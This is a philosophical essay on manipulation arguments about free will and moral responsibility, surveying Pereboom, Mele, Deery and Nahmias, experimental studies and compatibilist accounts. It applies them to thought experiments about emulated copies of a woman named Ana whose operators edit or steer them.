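Derk Pereboom approaches ordinary life in stages. In all four of his cases Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and only the causes of his reasoning change. As McKenna summarises the version from 2001, they are:

- **Steered.** Neuroscientists created Plum and produce his every state, moment by moment, with something like radio signals. They take him through a process of reasoning that ends in the murder.
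- **Programmed.** Neuroscientists created Plum but can't control him directly. They programmed him at the start to weigh reasons in a way that is often selfish, and in his circumstances this makes the murder inevitable.
- **Trained.** Plum's family and community drilled the same selfishness into him when he was too young to resist.
- **Ordinary.** Plum had a normal upbringing, but determinism is true, and the past and the laws fix his selfish reasoning and the murder.

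Pereboom stipulates that in every case Plum meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have proposed. Plum acts in character, no irresistible desire drives him, and he wants to be moved by the desires that move him. He responds to reasons in a sane, stable way, and he can generally control himself in the light of moral reasons. Pereboom claims that the steered Plum is not responsible and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible. He concludes that the ordinary Plum isn't responsible either. He thinks the best explanation is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case. He adds that those causes need not include people, because Plum would be just as blameless if a machine that had formed by accident did the neuroscientists' work.

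Ana's situations only partly fit this series. The designed mind is close to the programmed Plum, since its makers fixed its character and then left it alone. Biological Ana is like the ordinary Plum if determinism is true. The faithful copy's character has the same ordinary history, but unlike the ordinary Plum, the copy has an operator who could interfere at any time. None of the five situations matches the trained Plum, who is most like the girl whose parents raised her to be incapable of cruelty.

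The steered copy is a poor match for the steered Plum. Plum's neuroscientists produce all his states, so he has no other character for them to suppress. The copy's operator works against a character that the copy already has, and the dread returns as soon as the damping stops. Pereboom's later version of the case is closer to the copy's situation. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) describes this version, in which the neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts deliberating. The intervention makes him more selfish than he would have been, and without it he would not have killed anyone.

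Buckareff thinks that even this Plum doesn't act intentionally, so he can't be an example of someone who acts but isn't free. He compares Plum to a man whose intentions a neurophysiologist reads and then carries out by sending the right impulses to his muscles. The man's arm moves as he intended, but only because the neurophysiologist decided that it should. Buckareff sees the same fault in Plum's case, where other people guarantee the outcome by intervening directly in his brain. If he is right, the steered copy didn't sign in the full sense, and the operator used it to sign. That goes a bit far, because the copy read the terms, weighed them and meant to sign, and the operator interfered with one feeling along the way. Either way, the copy has been wronged, and its case is different from Ana's.

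The edited copy has no counterpart in Pereboom's 2001 series, because none of the Plums in it had an earlier character for anyone to change. So even if the series works, we can't put the edited copy or the steered copy at one end of it and conclude that Ana is unfree, because their operators acted on a character that already existed and nobody did that to Ana.

### Starting from the ordinary case

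If there is no relevant difference between Ernie and the man who grew from the same zygote in the usual way, we can also reason in the other direction. We would ordinarily call the second man free and responsible, so perhaps we should say the same of Ernie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this inference is at least as reasonable. To defend the premise that the two men don't differ, Mele has to treat Diana's role as irrelevant to Ernie's freedom, in which case it can hardly be a reason to think him unfree.

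McKenna develops this into what he calls a hard-line reply. A compatibilist who takes a soft line agrees that the manipulated agent isn't responsible and looks for a difference between that agent and the rest of us. McKenna thinks this usually works only temporarily, because the incompatibilist can rewrite the story to remove the difference. The hard-liner instead accepts that a manipulated agent might be responsible if the manipulation leaves him with everything a normal adult has.

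McKenna begins with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse or pride, resents insults, returns favours, and has grown up morally much as other people do. Somebody undecided about determinism shouldn't assume either that this Plum is responsible or that he isn't. Pereboom says that nothing relevant changes from case to case, so the same doubt ought to extend back through the trained Plum and the programmed Plum to the steered one. It is therefore not clear that the steered Plum lacks responsibility. McKenna says this is all he needs to show, because Pereboom's argument requires it to be clear.

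Pereboom replies that McKenna has picked the wrong kind of undecided person. Someone who is sure that nothing could settle the question will carry their doubt from one case to the next, but someone who is still inquiring should be open to persuasion, and a vivid case can persuade them. When this person sees neuroscientists producing Plum's thoughts, they notice how little control he has, and then that the ordinary Plum has no more.

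McKenna concedes that the case of the steered Plum supports incompatibilism, but he thinks other cases count against it. Religious conversion, the birth of a child or a change in hormones can transform someone's values without their permission, and we usually still hold them responsible. He also describes a woman who spent her childhood watching a parent die slowly through an early and brutal form of chemotherapy. She came to believe that nobody should waste their life, and she regards that childhood as a source of her freedom. Pereboom admits that most people would call her free and that this counts against his view.

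Her case wouldn't trouble someone who thinks the programmed Plum is unfree because people planned what he would be like, since nobody planned her childhood. But it does trouble Pereboom, who denies that the planning matters and so has to say that she is no freer than Plum. It is far from obvious that we should trust our reaction to Plum over our reaction to her, because we judge people with hard childhoods all the time and few of us have any practice in judging people built by neuroscientists.

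In his reply to Pereboom, McKenna reads the first case so that the neuroscientists' signals make up Plum's power to act rather than subvert it. On the same grounds, a designed mind with a full emotional and moral life could be responsible, even if its makers planned its character in detail. McKenna can still excuse the steered copy, because the operator subverted a working mind it already had.

### What the manipulation adds

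In *Aborting the zygote argument*, Kearns (2011) responds to the argument without requiring us to decide whether Ernie is free. He asks whether Diana's manipulation does anything to make Ernie unfree.

Suppose it does. If it makes him unfree only in combination with determinism, then determinism isn't enough by itself, and an ordinary person in a deterministic world may be free. If it makes him unfree even without determinism, then it would also do so in an undetermined world. But in that case he is unfree because he is somebody's tool, which isn't true of an ordinary person whose life the past has fixed.

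Suppose instead that the manipulation contributes nothing to Ernie's unfreedom. Then he should seem just as plainly unfree without it. Kearns tests this with several stories, all set in deterministic worlds. In one, Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life unlike the one she planned. In another, her mistake lets him find out about the plan, and he rebels and lives differently. The past and the laws of nature fix everything he does in these stories too, but hardly anyone who isn't already an incompatibilist would say he is unfree.

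Todd answers, in an earlier paper on the zygote argument, that the manipulation helps us see that Ernie is unfree without being what makes him unfree. This is possible in principle, just as dye sprayed on a weld can show a crack it didn't cause. But inspectors trust the dye because it doesn't show cracks in sound welds. We have no similar evidence that Diana's plan wouldn't make a free person look unfree, and when Kearns removes the plan but keeps the determinism, Ernie no longer seems unfree. Schlosser makes a related point in *Manipulation and the zygote argument*. If what makes Ernie look unfree isn't what makes him unfree, we ought to wonder whether he is unfree at all.

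An incompatibilist could say that people overlook the causes of their actions unless somebody points them out, which would explain why the impression fades once Diana fails. Pereboom quotes Spinoza making a similar point. But this reply assumes that there is something to overlook, which the zygote argument was supposed to establish.

Schlosser also attacks the premise that Ernie doesn't differ significantly from ordinary people. He gives the example of Eduard, who was conceived and brought up in the normal way. Diana knows that in certain circumstances Eduard will make a promise and break it, and she arranges for those circumstances to occur. Eduard still seems responsible, because the situation only brings out what he is already like. But suppose she arranges every situation he ever meets, including those that form his character in childhood and those that change it later, so that he does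 exactly what she wants. Schlosser thinks Eduard would then not be free. He thinks Ernie is in the same position, because Diana chose a zygote to fit everything that would happen to it, even though she never touches Ernie's surroundings after she makes it.

In a deterministic world without Diana, however, a man's zygote and circumstances also produce exactly one life. The only difference is that nobody intended that life. Schlosser's objection therefore depends on whether a plan can affect freedom when everything else stays the same.

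If Schlosser is right, the designed mind is better off than Ernie, because its makers chose its character but didn't arrange the events of its life to fit. An operator who also wrote every event in an emulation's simulated world would be much closer to Diana's position than any parent could be.

### If nobody is responsible

Pereboom's four cases all assume determinism, so a sceptic who thinks that nobody has free will must also deal with the possibility that determinism is false. Sceptics usually argue that chance would give Ana no more control over her refusal than a dice roll gives Courtenage's machine. Some libertarians reply that her reasons could cause her decision without guaranteeing it. This makes the decision look less like an accident, but her reasons have causes too, so she still isn't their ultimate source. Others say that she herself causes her decisions and that nothing causes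 her to do so, but many philosophers find this kind of causation incoherent or impossible. Anyone who agrees with Pereboom about Plum and rejects both replies must conclude that nobody has free will.

The same reasoning applies to emulations. An emulation didn't create itself any more than Ana did, and chance wouldn't help either of them. To a sceptic, the faithful copy has no defect that Ana doesn't share. More surprisingly, the sceptic would also say that the steered copy has no less free will than Ana, because Ana never had any.

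This is less drastic than it sounds, because Pereboom denies only one kind of responsibility. On the definition that McKenna takes from him, a person is responsible if she deserves blame simply because she knowingly did wrong, regardless of any good the blame might do or any rules people might have agreed on. Scepticism rules out blame that relies on this kind of desert, but blame can have other purposes. If the man who went to a party and forgot about his neighbour's cat has a sceptical neighbour, she can't think that he deserves to suffer for it. She can still tell him that he let her down, ask him to make amends, and give her keys to someone else next time. She could treat an emulation that broke a promise in the same way. Scepticism also leaves room for some kinds of praise. Pereboom says that we can enjoy and celebrate what the woman with the dying parent made of her life, even if she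 isn't responsible for it in his sense.

A sceptic also has good reason to treat the steered copy differently from Ana's colleague. Reasoning with the colleague might change what he does in future, but reasoning with the copy is useless while the operator keeps damping its dread, so the sceptic should deal with the operator. The sceptic doesn't have to enforce the copy's contract either. The colleague understood what he was signing, and nobody interfered with him while he thought about it. Those are sensible conditions for holding people to their agreements, even if nobody ever deserves blame.

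The right not to be hurt doesn't depend on free will either. Babies have no free will on any theory, but it is still wrong to hurt them because they can suffer. If emulations can suffer, they have the same right. Scepticism about free will even gives them some extra protection, since nobody could justify making an emulation suffer by saying it deserved to.

But scepticism also removes a protection. People who believe in desert can object that a punishment is more than the offender deserves, or that an innocent person deserves none. A sceptic can't make that objection to an operator who wants to edit every emulation that might cause trouble, and needs some other limit on what operators may do for the sake of safety. Autonomy could provide one. Even if nobody has free will, Ana's copy has its own plans and values, and an operator who rewrites them stops it from living by them.

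## Whether it matters that the cause was a person with a plan

Ana dreads being tied down because of a bad lease that nobody arranged for that purpose, whereas the designed mind's makers deliberately gave it a liking for long commitments. Neither Ana nor the mind chose the trait that determined their decisions. Still, many people feel it is worse to be made to somebody's specification than to be the product of genes and luck, and some philosophers agree.

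### Habermas on the programmed child

Jürgen Habermas defends this view in *The Future of Human Nature*, a book about parents who might one day choose their children's genes. He argues that if a young woman learns her parents picked some of her traits before she was born, to suit their own hopes, she can no longer see herself as the sole author of her life.

Habermas worries that a genetically designed child can't answer back to the parent who designed her, though he doesn't assume that genes settle what people do. A father who wants a musician in the family may send his daughter to lessons, praise her and nag her. She can argue with him, and at twenty she can decide that he was wrong to want it. If he had ordered the talent from a clinic, he would have acted on his hopes before there was anyone to discuss them with. Habermas adds that the two could never swap roles, since she can't design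 her father. He makes an exception for preventing serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would have agreed.

Parents also shape their children on purpose, and do much of it before the children can argue. A three-year-old has no say in which language she learns or which god she prays to. Habermas can say that she will be able to criticise her upbringing later, but the woman with the engineered talent can criticise her parents later too, and she can give up music. Perfect pitch probably leaves her freer to do that than ten years of compulsory practice would. If she couldn't give it up, she would have the same complaint as a designed mind that can't change, and the complaint would be just as serious if an unlucky mutation had caused the compulsion.

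Chance doesn't make anyone the author of their own traits either. If her parents hadn't intervened, the shuffling of genes at conception would still have given her traits she didn't choose.

Part of Habermas's argument still holds. Unlike a woman who is tone-deaf by bad luck, the engineered musician has somebody to resent, and finding out that her parents chose her talent for a purpose could sour her feelings about the talent and her relations with them. That is a good reason for parents to hesitate, but it doesn't show that she plays the piano unfreely. The edited copy has a stronger complaint than she does, because the operator could have discussed the change with Ana first.

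### The soft-line reply

Compatibilists who take the "soft line" on Ernie and Plum need some difference between a manipulated man and an ordinary man in a deterministic world, and the manipulator's plan is an obvious candidate. *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (Sripada, 2011) attributes the term "soft line" to the philosopher Robert Kane.

Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* mentions a direct version of this reply, which makes the absence of intentional manipulation a condition of responsibility. This condition gives compatibilists the verdict they want, but it looks ad hoc. It also implies that Plum might be responsible if a machine formed by accident replaced the neuroscientists, and it is hard to see how someone else's intention could make that difference to his control.

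Fischer himself thinks that a planner who settles everything at the beginning of a man's life can leave him responsible, but that neuroscientists who work directly on his decision can't. Harry Frankfurt said something similar in 1975, in a passage that Sripada quotes. Frankfurt imagined a devil, or a neurologist, with complete power over somebody's mind. The subject isn't free if the devil keeps adjusting him, but he may well be if the devil gives him a stable character and then leaves him alone. For both philosophers, when and how the planner interferes matters much more than whether there was a plan.

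### Who is the source of the signature?

In 2017 Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias tried to explain what a plan does that other causes don't. They use an interventionist theory of causation, in which one thing causes another if changing the first, without otherwise interfering, would change the second. Some causes keep their effect when circumstances change, and others lose it easily. Suppose a radiator is keeping a room at 20 degrees because somebody set the thermostat to 20. If you open a window, the radiator will get hotter, but the room will stay at about 20. So the thermostat setting is a better guide to the room's temperature than the radiator's heat is, even though the radiator warms the air.

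On Deery and Nahmias's account, the source of an action is the cause that predicts and controls it across the widest range of circumstances. A manipulator is the source if his intention does this better than the agent's own states do.

An operator might be prepared to keep readjusting Ana's copy until it signs. If the firm cuts the pay, or a friend reminds the copy about the lease, the dread builds faster, but the operator damps it harder and the copy still signs. It would sign whether it began the week mildly reluctant or terrified, so its own attitude to commitment hardly predicts what it does. The source of the signature is the operator's intention, because the copy would not have signed if he had wanted it to refuse.

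Suppose a technician starts a faithful copy and leaves it alone. Starting the copy is one cause of its refusal, since it couldn't have refused without running. But the copy will decline whether the technician hopes it will sign, hopes it will refuse, or doesn't care. If we reduce the copy's dread or double the pay, its answer may well change. The refusal depends on what the copy is like and what the firm offers, just as Ana's does, so the copy is the source of the refusal.

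Determinism doesn't change this. If it is true, the state of the world a century ago fixed Ana's refusal, but most small changes to that state would have led to a very different present, perhaps one without Ana. Her settled intention to decline, by contrast, would have led her to refuse in many different circumstances. Deery and Nahmias conclude that an ordinary person in a deterministic world, unlike a manipulated person, can be the source of what she does.

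This explains why intentions seem special. Someone with a plan notices obstacles and works around them, which genes and bad weather don't do. It also means the planner needn't be a person, since a program the operator left running to damp the dread would control the outcome just as firmly.

But the account may depend more on facts about the manipulator than on facts about the victim. Suppose a hardware fault happens to damp the copy's dread at exactly the moments when the operator would have done it. The fault has no aim, and a small change in the week's events would have put it out of step with the dread. It is therefore a poor candidate for the source of the signature, and the account may treat the copy's own states as the source by default. Yet the copy has gone through the same week, with the same feeling rising and fading for no reason it can find, so if the operator's damping excuses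 it, the fault should too.

Persuasion raises the opposite problem. A friend determined to get Ana to sign might keep finding honest arguments until one convinced her. If the friend were patient enough, Ana would sign in a wide range of circumstances, but nobody would say she had signed unfreely. Deery and Nahmias could answer that the friend succeeds only if Ana finds the arguments good, so her own judgement still controls the result. That seems right, but it relies on the friend having influenced Ana through her reasoning, which a measure of how firmly the friend controls the outcome leaves out.

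*Desperately seeking sourcehood* raises a more technical objection. It distinguishes two forms of causal invariance, the steadiness that Deery and Nahmias rely on, and points out that they can conflict. It argues that however we settle the conflict, we either hold the wrong people responsible or lose the reply to manipulation arguments. It is easy to construct a case where two kinds of steadiness conflict. If an operator can damp a copy's dread but can't create it, he can get a signature whatever the firm offers, but he can't bring about a refusal. His power holds across changes in the offer but reaches only one outcome. The copy's judgement could have led to signing, declining or asking for a shorter term, but only in the weeks when he left it alone. The phrase "the widest range" doesn't specify which of these ranges to measure.

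### A planner who acts once

Suppose an operator makes all his adjustments in advance. He runs test copies through the week of the offer, changing the edit each time, until he finds an edit that makes the copy sign. Then he starts a fresh copy with that edit and does not intervene again.

Whether he is the source depends on which circumstances we vary. If the firm had offered less money, he would have found a different edit and the copy would still have signed, so his intention looks like the source. But if an old friend rings on the Wednesday, after he has left, and talks the copy through the whole story of the lease, nobody is there to correct for the call. Whether the copy signs then depends on what it makes of the conversation.

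The goddess Diana presents the same problem. If the world had been different on the day she made Ernie's zygote, she would have made a different one. After that day she does nothing. Deery and Nahmias want to treat Ernie differently from ordinary people, so they have to count the circumstances before his conception. But what could have happened while an agent was making a decision seems more relevant to who controls it. By that standard Ernie is the source of his own action, and so is the edited copy whose operator is on holiday.

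In a later paper, *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias question whether such a planner could exist. They argue that determinism doesn't make perfect prediction possible in any world with laws of nature like ours. If so, we can't turn an ordinary deterministic world into Ernie's just by adding a clever goddess. She would need powers that no one in such a world could have, or would have to stay and correct her mistakes, like the operator who steers. An incompatibilist can answer that a thought experiment may use an impossible planner as long as we can tell what would follow. An emulation also has less reason than Ana to be reassured by the argument, because an operator who controls everything that reaches a copy can run the same week twice and know the second result in advance.

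### What people say about such cases

Phillips and Shaw's *Manipulating morality* came close to testing the effect of a plan by itself. In the first study, 78 people read about a government that destroys its own country's food stores. Some hungry factory workers hear of a village with food to spare, raid it and kill innocent people. In one version the government burns the stores to cause the raid, and in the other it burns them by mistake. The workers know nothing about this and are equally hungry in both versions. Readers blamed them less when the government had planned the raid, with an average rating of 4.35 against 5.32.

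In both versions of the second study, with 334 people, the government planned a raid on one particular village. Readers blamed the workers slightly less for raiding that village than for raiding a different one (3.89 against 4.27), but blamed the government equally. Phillips and Shaw's further studies suggest that when a plan succeeds, people see the planner as controlling the agent. This shows that plans affect our judgements, but it also gives us a reason to distrust those judgements, because the workers had just as much control over what they did whichever village they raided.

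Manipulation usually involves more than a plan. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, tried to find out which part of it matters. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using variations on six stories. In one, something falls from a skyscraper into a cup of coffee, a businessman at the table jumps up, and the table knocks over a man called Cedric, who dies. The experiments added the elements of manipulation one at a time, and readers rated responsibility on a seven-point scale.

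Averaged over the six stories, ratings of the second agent (here the businessman) did not differ significantly by whether a person or something else started the chain of events, whether that person acted on purpose, or whether he foresaw the effect. Ratings fell a little, from 4.93 to 4.53, if the first agent intended to make the second act. When the second agent himself meant to kill, they fell from 5.44 to 4.87 if the first agent also intended the death. They fell much more, from 5.42 to 3.63, when the first agent used something like a drug that made the businessman want to kill, instead of acting through his surroundings, for instance by splashing him with hot coffee. Only in these drug-like cases did the average fall below the midpoint of the scale. Murray and Lombrozo call this bypassing, because the drug goes around the person's normal way of reasoning and forming desires.

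They explain the pattern much as Deery and Nahmias would: the more firmly an outcome depends on one person's intentions, the less it depends on anybody else's. They also think the result undermines manipulation arguments, because manipulation excuses people when it bypasses their reasoning, but determinism as such doesn't bypass anyone's reasoning, and manipulation without bypassing doesn't excuse people enough to support the arguments.

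Every drug in these stories was part of someone's plan, however, so the experiments don't show how people would judge a businessman who swallowed one by accident. Murray and Lombrozo describe an earlier study by Adam Feltz that offers some evidence. In it, people excused a man less when a brain tumour had interfered with him than when another person had. Bypassing and planning therefore both seem to matter. Murray and Lombrozo also cite work in which people distinguished actual manipulation from the mere possibility of it, so an operator's unused power to interfere may not count against a faithful copy.

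Sripada asked what people think has gone wrong inside the manipulated person. He gave 240 people a story in which Bill thinks carefully and then murders Mrs White. Half read that Dr Z had taken Bill from an orphanage as a baby and raised him to want her dead. The rest read that another family adopted Bill before Dr Z could start, and that he came to hate her by chance. Of those who read the adoption version, 91% agreed that Bill killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read the Dr Z version. Sripada also asked whether Bill had false or limited information, and whether the killing reflected who he was deep down. Answers to these questions accounted for 82% of the difference between the groups. Another 120 people read the Dr Z version with an added paragraph explaining that Bill had learned right from wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and acted on his own values.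 Of these, 66% said he had free will.

So a good part of the reaction to Dr Z comes from assuming that he damaged Bill. In *Outsourcing the Deep Self*, Björnsson objects that judgements about the real Bill explain only part of the effect. Readers might also decide first that Bill isn't to blame, and then say that the killing wasn't really him because that is a natural way to excuse him. Sripada's statistics can't rule this out.

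Dr Z spends years on Bill, whereas Diana acts once. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova tested reactions to a planner like Diana by telling people about a goddess who creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man who, at thirty, kills his aunt for her money. In other versions, he uses his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. The goddess never interferes again. Some of the 532 people whose answers Cova kept read instead about an ordinary conception or a goddess who could foresee the future only with high probability. Among those who read the standard zygote story, 88% gave answers that on balance held the man responsible.

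On a scale from −3 to 3, the murderer's average rating was 1.90 when the goddess had created him and 2.73 when she hadn't, but she made no significant difference to the credit people gave the founder of the shelter. Whether her foresight was perfect also made no significant difference, so determinism doesn't seem to be what bothered people. A second study, which asked 1,111 people about a man who finds a wallet, had a similar result, and 78% held him responsible in the zygote version. Cova suggests that people expect everyone to be good deep down, and so suspect outside interference more readily when someone does wrong. That would explain why the goddess reduced the murderer's rating but not the philanthropist's credit, whereas a loss of control ought to affect blame and credit alike.

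### What the answers can settle

These results matter because manipulation arguments start from a reaction that readers are supposed to share. If most people hold the goddess's creature responsible, nobody can treat it as obvious that he isn't. Sripada points out that an incompatibilist could rely instead on the consequence argument or on Strawson's argument. But those apply to everyone equally, so the manipulator would be unnecessary.

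Mele doubts that untrained people's reactions tell us much about such complicated stories. He would rather ask people who have thought hard about free will and remain undecided. Cova answers that Mele himself expects some of these people to react differently depending on whether Ernie poisons his aunt or gives money to a shelter, which is how Cova's participants reacted. This is suggestive, but Mele was predicting their reactions, and nobody has reported asking them.

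A majority can be mistaken too. People who excuse workers for raiding the village that somebody else had in mind are probably making a mistake, and we can't use surveys to learn which of our other reactions are like that one. But surveys can show that people are reacting to something other than what a philosopher thought. Someone who was sure that the plan made Bill unfree may read Sripada's extra paragraph and realize that they had been picturing an ignorant or divided man.

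None of these stories is about a mind on a computer, but Cova's goddess is fairly close to the makers of the designed mind, who gave it a character and then let it decide about the contract. Most of the participants would presumably hold that mind responsible for signing if they accepted that it could be responsible for anything. Nahmias, Corey Allen and Bradley Loveall examined that condition in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, using descriptions of humanoid robots. People who were more willing to attribute conscious emotions to a robot were also more willing to attribute free will to it. So someone who refuses to call the designed mind free may be doubting that it could have conscious emotions, rather than objecting to its makers' plan.

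## What compatibilists require of an agent and of its past

Compatibilists can accept that Ana didn't choose her character, and that other people chose the designed mind's character, and still call both free. But they don't think every mind is free all the time, so they have to say what a free agent needs. Some consider only how the agent's mind is working when it acts. Others also ask how the agent got its values, and for them an emulation switched on this morning is a difficult case.

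### Acting on the desires you want to act on

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt based an account of free will on the fact that people have desires about their desires. A man on a diet may want a slice of cake but also want to act on his desire to be thinner instead. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that actually moves that person to act. As Cyr explains in *Carving a Life from Legacy* (2018), a person has free will on this account if she is free to have the will she wants. Whichever desire she acts on, she could have acted on a different one. If the man eats the cake because he can't act on his desire to be thinner, his will isn't free.

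Frankfurt later put more weight on being wholehearted. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele 2025) quotes passages in which he says that someone who acts on a desire is responsible for the action if she has no reservations about the desire and it fits in well with the rest of her mind. In his view, how she got the desire makes no difference, even if it came from a manipulator who gave her a whole new character.

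Biological Ana wants the money, but she also wants to be able to leave, and after a week's thought she wants to act on the second desire. She does, so she declines freely, and so does her faithful copy. The designed mind likes long commitments and is happy to act on that liking. The edited copy wants the job and doesn't mind wanting it. All four are free by Frankfurt's standards. The steered copy isn't, because the operator's damping kept it from acting on its wish to be able to leave. Its readiness to sign also fits badly with the rest of its mind, which is why it has regrets by morning.

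The edited copy satisfies this account too easily. Ana went back and forth all week and may still think about the money, whereas the copy signed without any doubts. If being free means being wholehearted, an operator can make an emulation freer by deleting its doubts, and the freest emulation would be one that never hesitated over anything. Frankfurt could say that wholeheartedness isn't a matter of degree, and that Ana was wholehearted once she made up her mind. But an operator could still turn a hopelessly torn copy into a free agent just by deleting the side of its conflict he didn't like.

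### Three conditions for people and machines

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, doesn't ask whether agents approve of their desires. He proposes that a person or a machine has free will if and only if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it can act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action that it could take.
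- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted without it, and would still have acted with it in other, similar circumstances. List gives the example of voting in a committee. His intention to vote yes is a difference-making cause of his raising his arm, because he would not raise it without the intention, and with the intention he would raise it even if the circumstances were slightly different.

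He suggests testing whether a machine meets the conditions by asking whether, to explain its behaviour well, we have to treat it as an agent choosing between options. He doesn't require the machine to have controlled the events that formed its personality, and he points out that a judge in a breach-of-contract case doesn't require that of people either.

The faithful copy, the edited copy and the designed mind all easily meet the three conditions. We would explain what each did by what it wanted, what it thought of the terms, and which option it chose. The steered copy is a harder case. It would not have signed without intending to, and with that intention it would still have signed on another day or with another pen. So its intention made the difference, and the copy seems to have had causal control. The operator caused the intention, but the three conditions don't cover where an intention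 came from.

List could answer that declining was never really open to the copy. He thinks a good explanation tells us why an agent did one thing rather than another, and the copy signed rather than declined because the operator kept damping its dread. He could also require that more of the copy's attitudes make a difference to its decision, since the dread that mattered most to Ana's decision had no effect on the copy's. List allows that his conditions may need fine-tuning, and they seem to need it here.

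### Responding to reasons

In a 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza don't require that an agent could have done otherwise. They look at the process that led to an action, which they call the mechanism, and ask what the same mechanism would have done if the reasons had been different. An agent acting on that mechanism must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. There must also be at least one possible situation in which the mechanism would lead the agent to act differently because there was good reason to. A man fails the first condition if he would turn down a contract because of a £50,000 penalty but, with everything else equal, would accept one with a £100,000 penalty. A woman so afraid of flying that nothing could get her onto a plane fails the second, even if she recognises every reason to go.

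Ana passes the test of responding to reasons, because she would have signed if offered enough money and would have refused at once if the firm had asked her to overlook cracks. The faithful copy and the edited copy also pass, as does the designed mind, unless its liking for commitment is so strong that nothing could outweigh it. If Ana's dread had been a true phobia, the edited copy would respond to reasons better than she would.

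Whether the steered copy passes depends on what we count as the mechanism. The copy's own deliberation responds to reasons as well as Ana's does, but by itself it would have ended in a refusal, so it can't be all that produced the signature. The operator also damped the dread as much as he needed to. Together, the deliberation and the operator would have produced a signature on almost any terms, so a mechanism that includes both barely responds to reasons. If he instead damped the dread by a fixed amount, the copy would refuse at half the pay, and the mechanism might pass even though he was still interfering.

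Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be the agent's own, which may rule out responsibility in the case of the gentler operator. An agent makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it. As Mele explains, she has to see herself as someone whose choices affect the world, and as a fair target for attitudes such as gratitude and resentment. She must also base these beliefs on the evidence. Children get that evidence when they break things and somebody is cross with them. The steered copy may have taken responsibility for its ordinary deliberation but not for deliberation that an operator secretly adjusts.

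This requirement concerns the agent's past because the agent must already have acquired the evidence. The designed mind's makers can give it the belief that people may fairly praise or blame it, but at first that belief isn't based on anything it has learned. It may have to work for a while before it is responsible for anything. It would gain some evidence for the belief if, for example, it missed a crack and saw a lorry driver hurt as a result.

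Mele doubts that the belief must come from evidence. He imagines Phil, a kind man who thinks, for philosophical reasons, that nobody ever deserves praise or blame. Overnight, surgeons implant the belief that people sometimes do, without drawing on anything Phil has experienced. The next morning he helps to build a house for charity, as he often does, and thinks he deserves some credit. Few readers would deny him credit just because the belief was implanted. That seems right, but Phil already had decades of experience that supported the belief, and had drawn a different conclusion from it. The designed mind has no such experience, so Phil's case doesn't show that it needs none.

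### Ann, Beth and the unsafe bridges

Fischer and Ravizza say what an agent must have in its past. Mele prefers to say what must not be there, because he doesn't want to rule out an agent that is responsible for the very first thing it does. On his account, a man doesn't act freely, and isn't responsible for what he does, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators got hold of him, his values ruled out his even wanting to do such a thing.
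2. He was responsible for having those values.
3. Very recently, manipulators suddenly and radically changed his values so that the action attracted him. He didn't consent to this, and he isn't responsible for it.
4. As a result, either he can't bring himself to do anything else, or he can do so only because of implanted values that are radically unlike the ones he lost.

These conditions fit some of Mele's examples better than others. One example is Beth, the philosopher whose dean hired brainwashers to give her Ann's devotion to work. In Cyr's version, from *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*, Beth then stays late at the office to review a journal manuscript, which she would not otherwise have done.

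The edited copy's case is very similar, except that its operator changed much less. But Ana found the decision closer than she expected, so her values didn't rule out wanting to sign. Mele's conditions therefore don't excuse the copy.

They fit a grimmer version of Beth's story better. In this version, Beth was self-centred and rather cruel at school, and spent years making herself kind. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, who has trained himself to torture animals without feeling squeamish. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but when she examines it she finds that it is consistent with everything she now values, and she kills him.

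An operator could do something like this to an emulation. Suppose the firm wants an inspector who will pass unsafe bridges, and Ana has spent twenty years becoming someone who could not be tempted to do that. If the operator edits a copy of her so thoroughly that it passes such bridges cheerfully, all four conditions hold, provided that Ana's twenty years count as part of the copy's past.

Mele's account leaves a good deal open between this case and the contract. He thinks people are sometimes responsible for acting on implanted values. When his four conditions don't cover a case, he considers how far the new values are from the old ones and whether the person would have had any chance of acting that way without the manipulation. Both suggest that the copy has a weaker excuse for signing the contract than Beth has for the murder, because the edit was small and Ana might have signed in a slightly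 different week.

### Starting with values you didn't choose

Cyr denies that past manipulation is enough to excuse what someone does. A child's first free action must come from a character she did nothing freely to shape, since freely shaping it would have been an earlier free action. So if people are ever free, they can be free while acting on values they found themselves with. Beth is in that position on the morning after the brainwashing, so Cyr concludes that she can be free too.

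He develops the point through Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Treatment for a brain tumour leaves a boy called Mark unable to enjoy anything. Nearly two decades later, a doctor repairs the damage with an artificial network modelled on the brains of 4,000 dead men. At first, Mark likes almost everything. He finds everyone beautiful and gives every piece of music at least 18 out of 20. Then the doctor gives him controls over how much he enjoys each thing, and he has to choose his own tastes. He makes himself crave fruit instead of junk food. He switches off his interest in other people for a week, then switches it back on when a woman called Julia comes into the bookshop where he works. They begin to see each other, but she leaves him when he tells her the whole story, because she doesn't want a relationship with 4,000 dead men.

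Mark worries that he didn't really choose Julia. By the end he thinks his case differs from other people's only in detail, because evolution and their parents gave them their tastes too. Cyr agrees, and thinks the same applies to an artificial mind whose makers chose its desires.

Mark already has some values to guide him when he chooses his values, although he appears to have none. He prefers fruit because it is good for him, and he wants to love one person above all others because most of the donors did. If he had valued nothing, he would have had no reason to touch the controls.

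In his more recent paper, Cyr argues that a person's past can still affect how responsible she is. Control comes in degrees, and we have less control over an action if it comes from a character we had no part in forming. This is why we often blame a film villain less once we learn about his childhood. Beth is responsible for reviewing the manuscript, but less so than Ann would be. She becomes more responsible as she lives with her new values, questions them and decides which to keep. On this view, the edited copy is responsible for signing, but less so than Ana's colleague, and the difference should shrink over the years.

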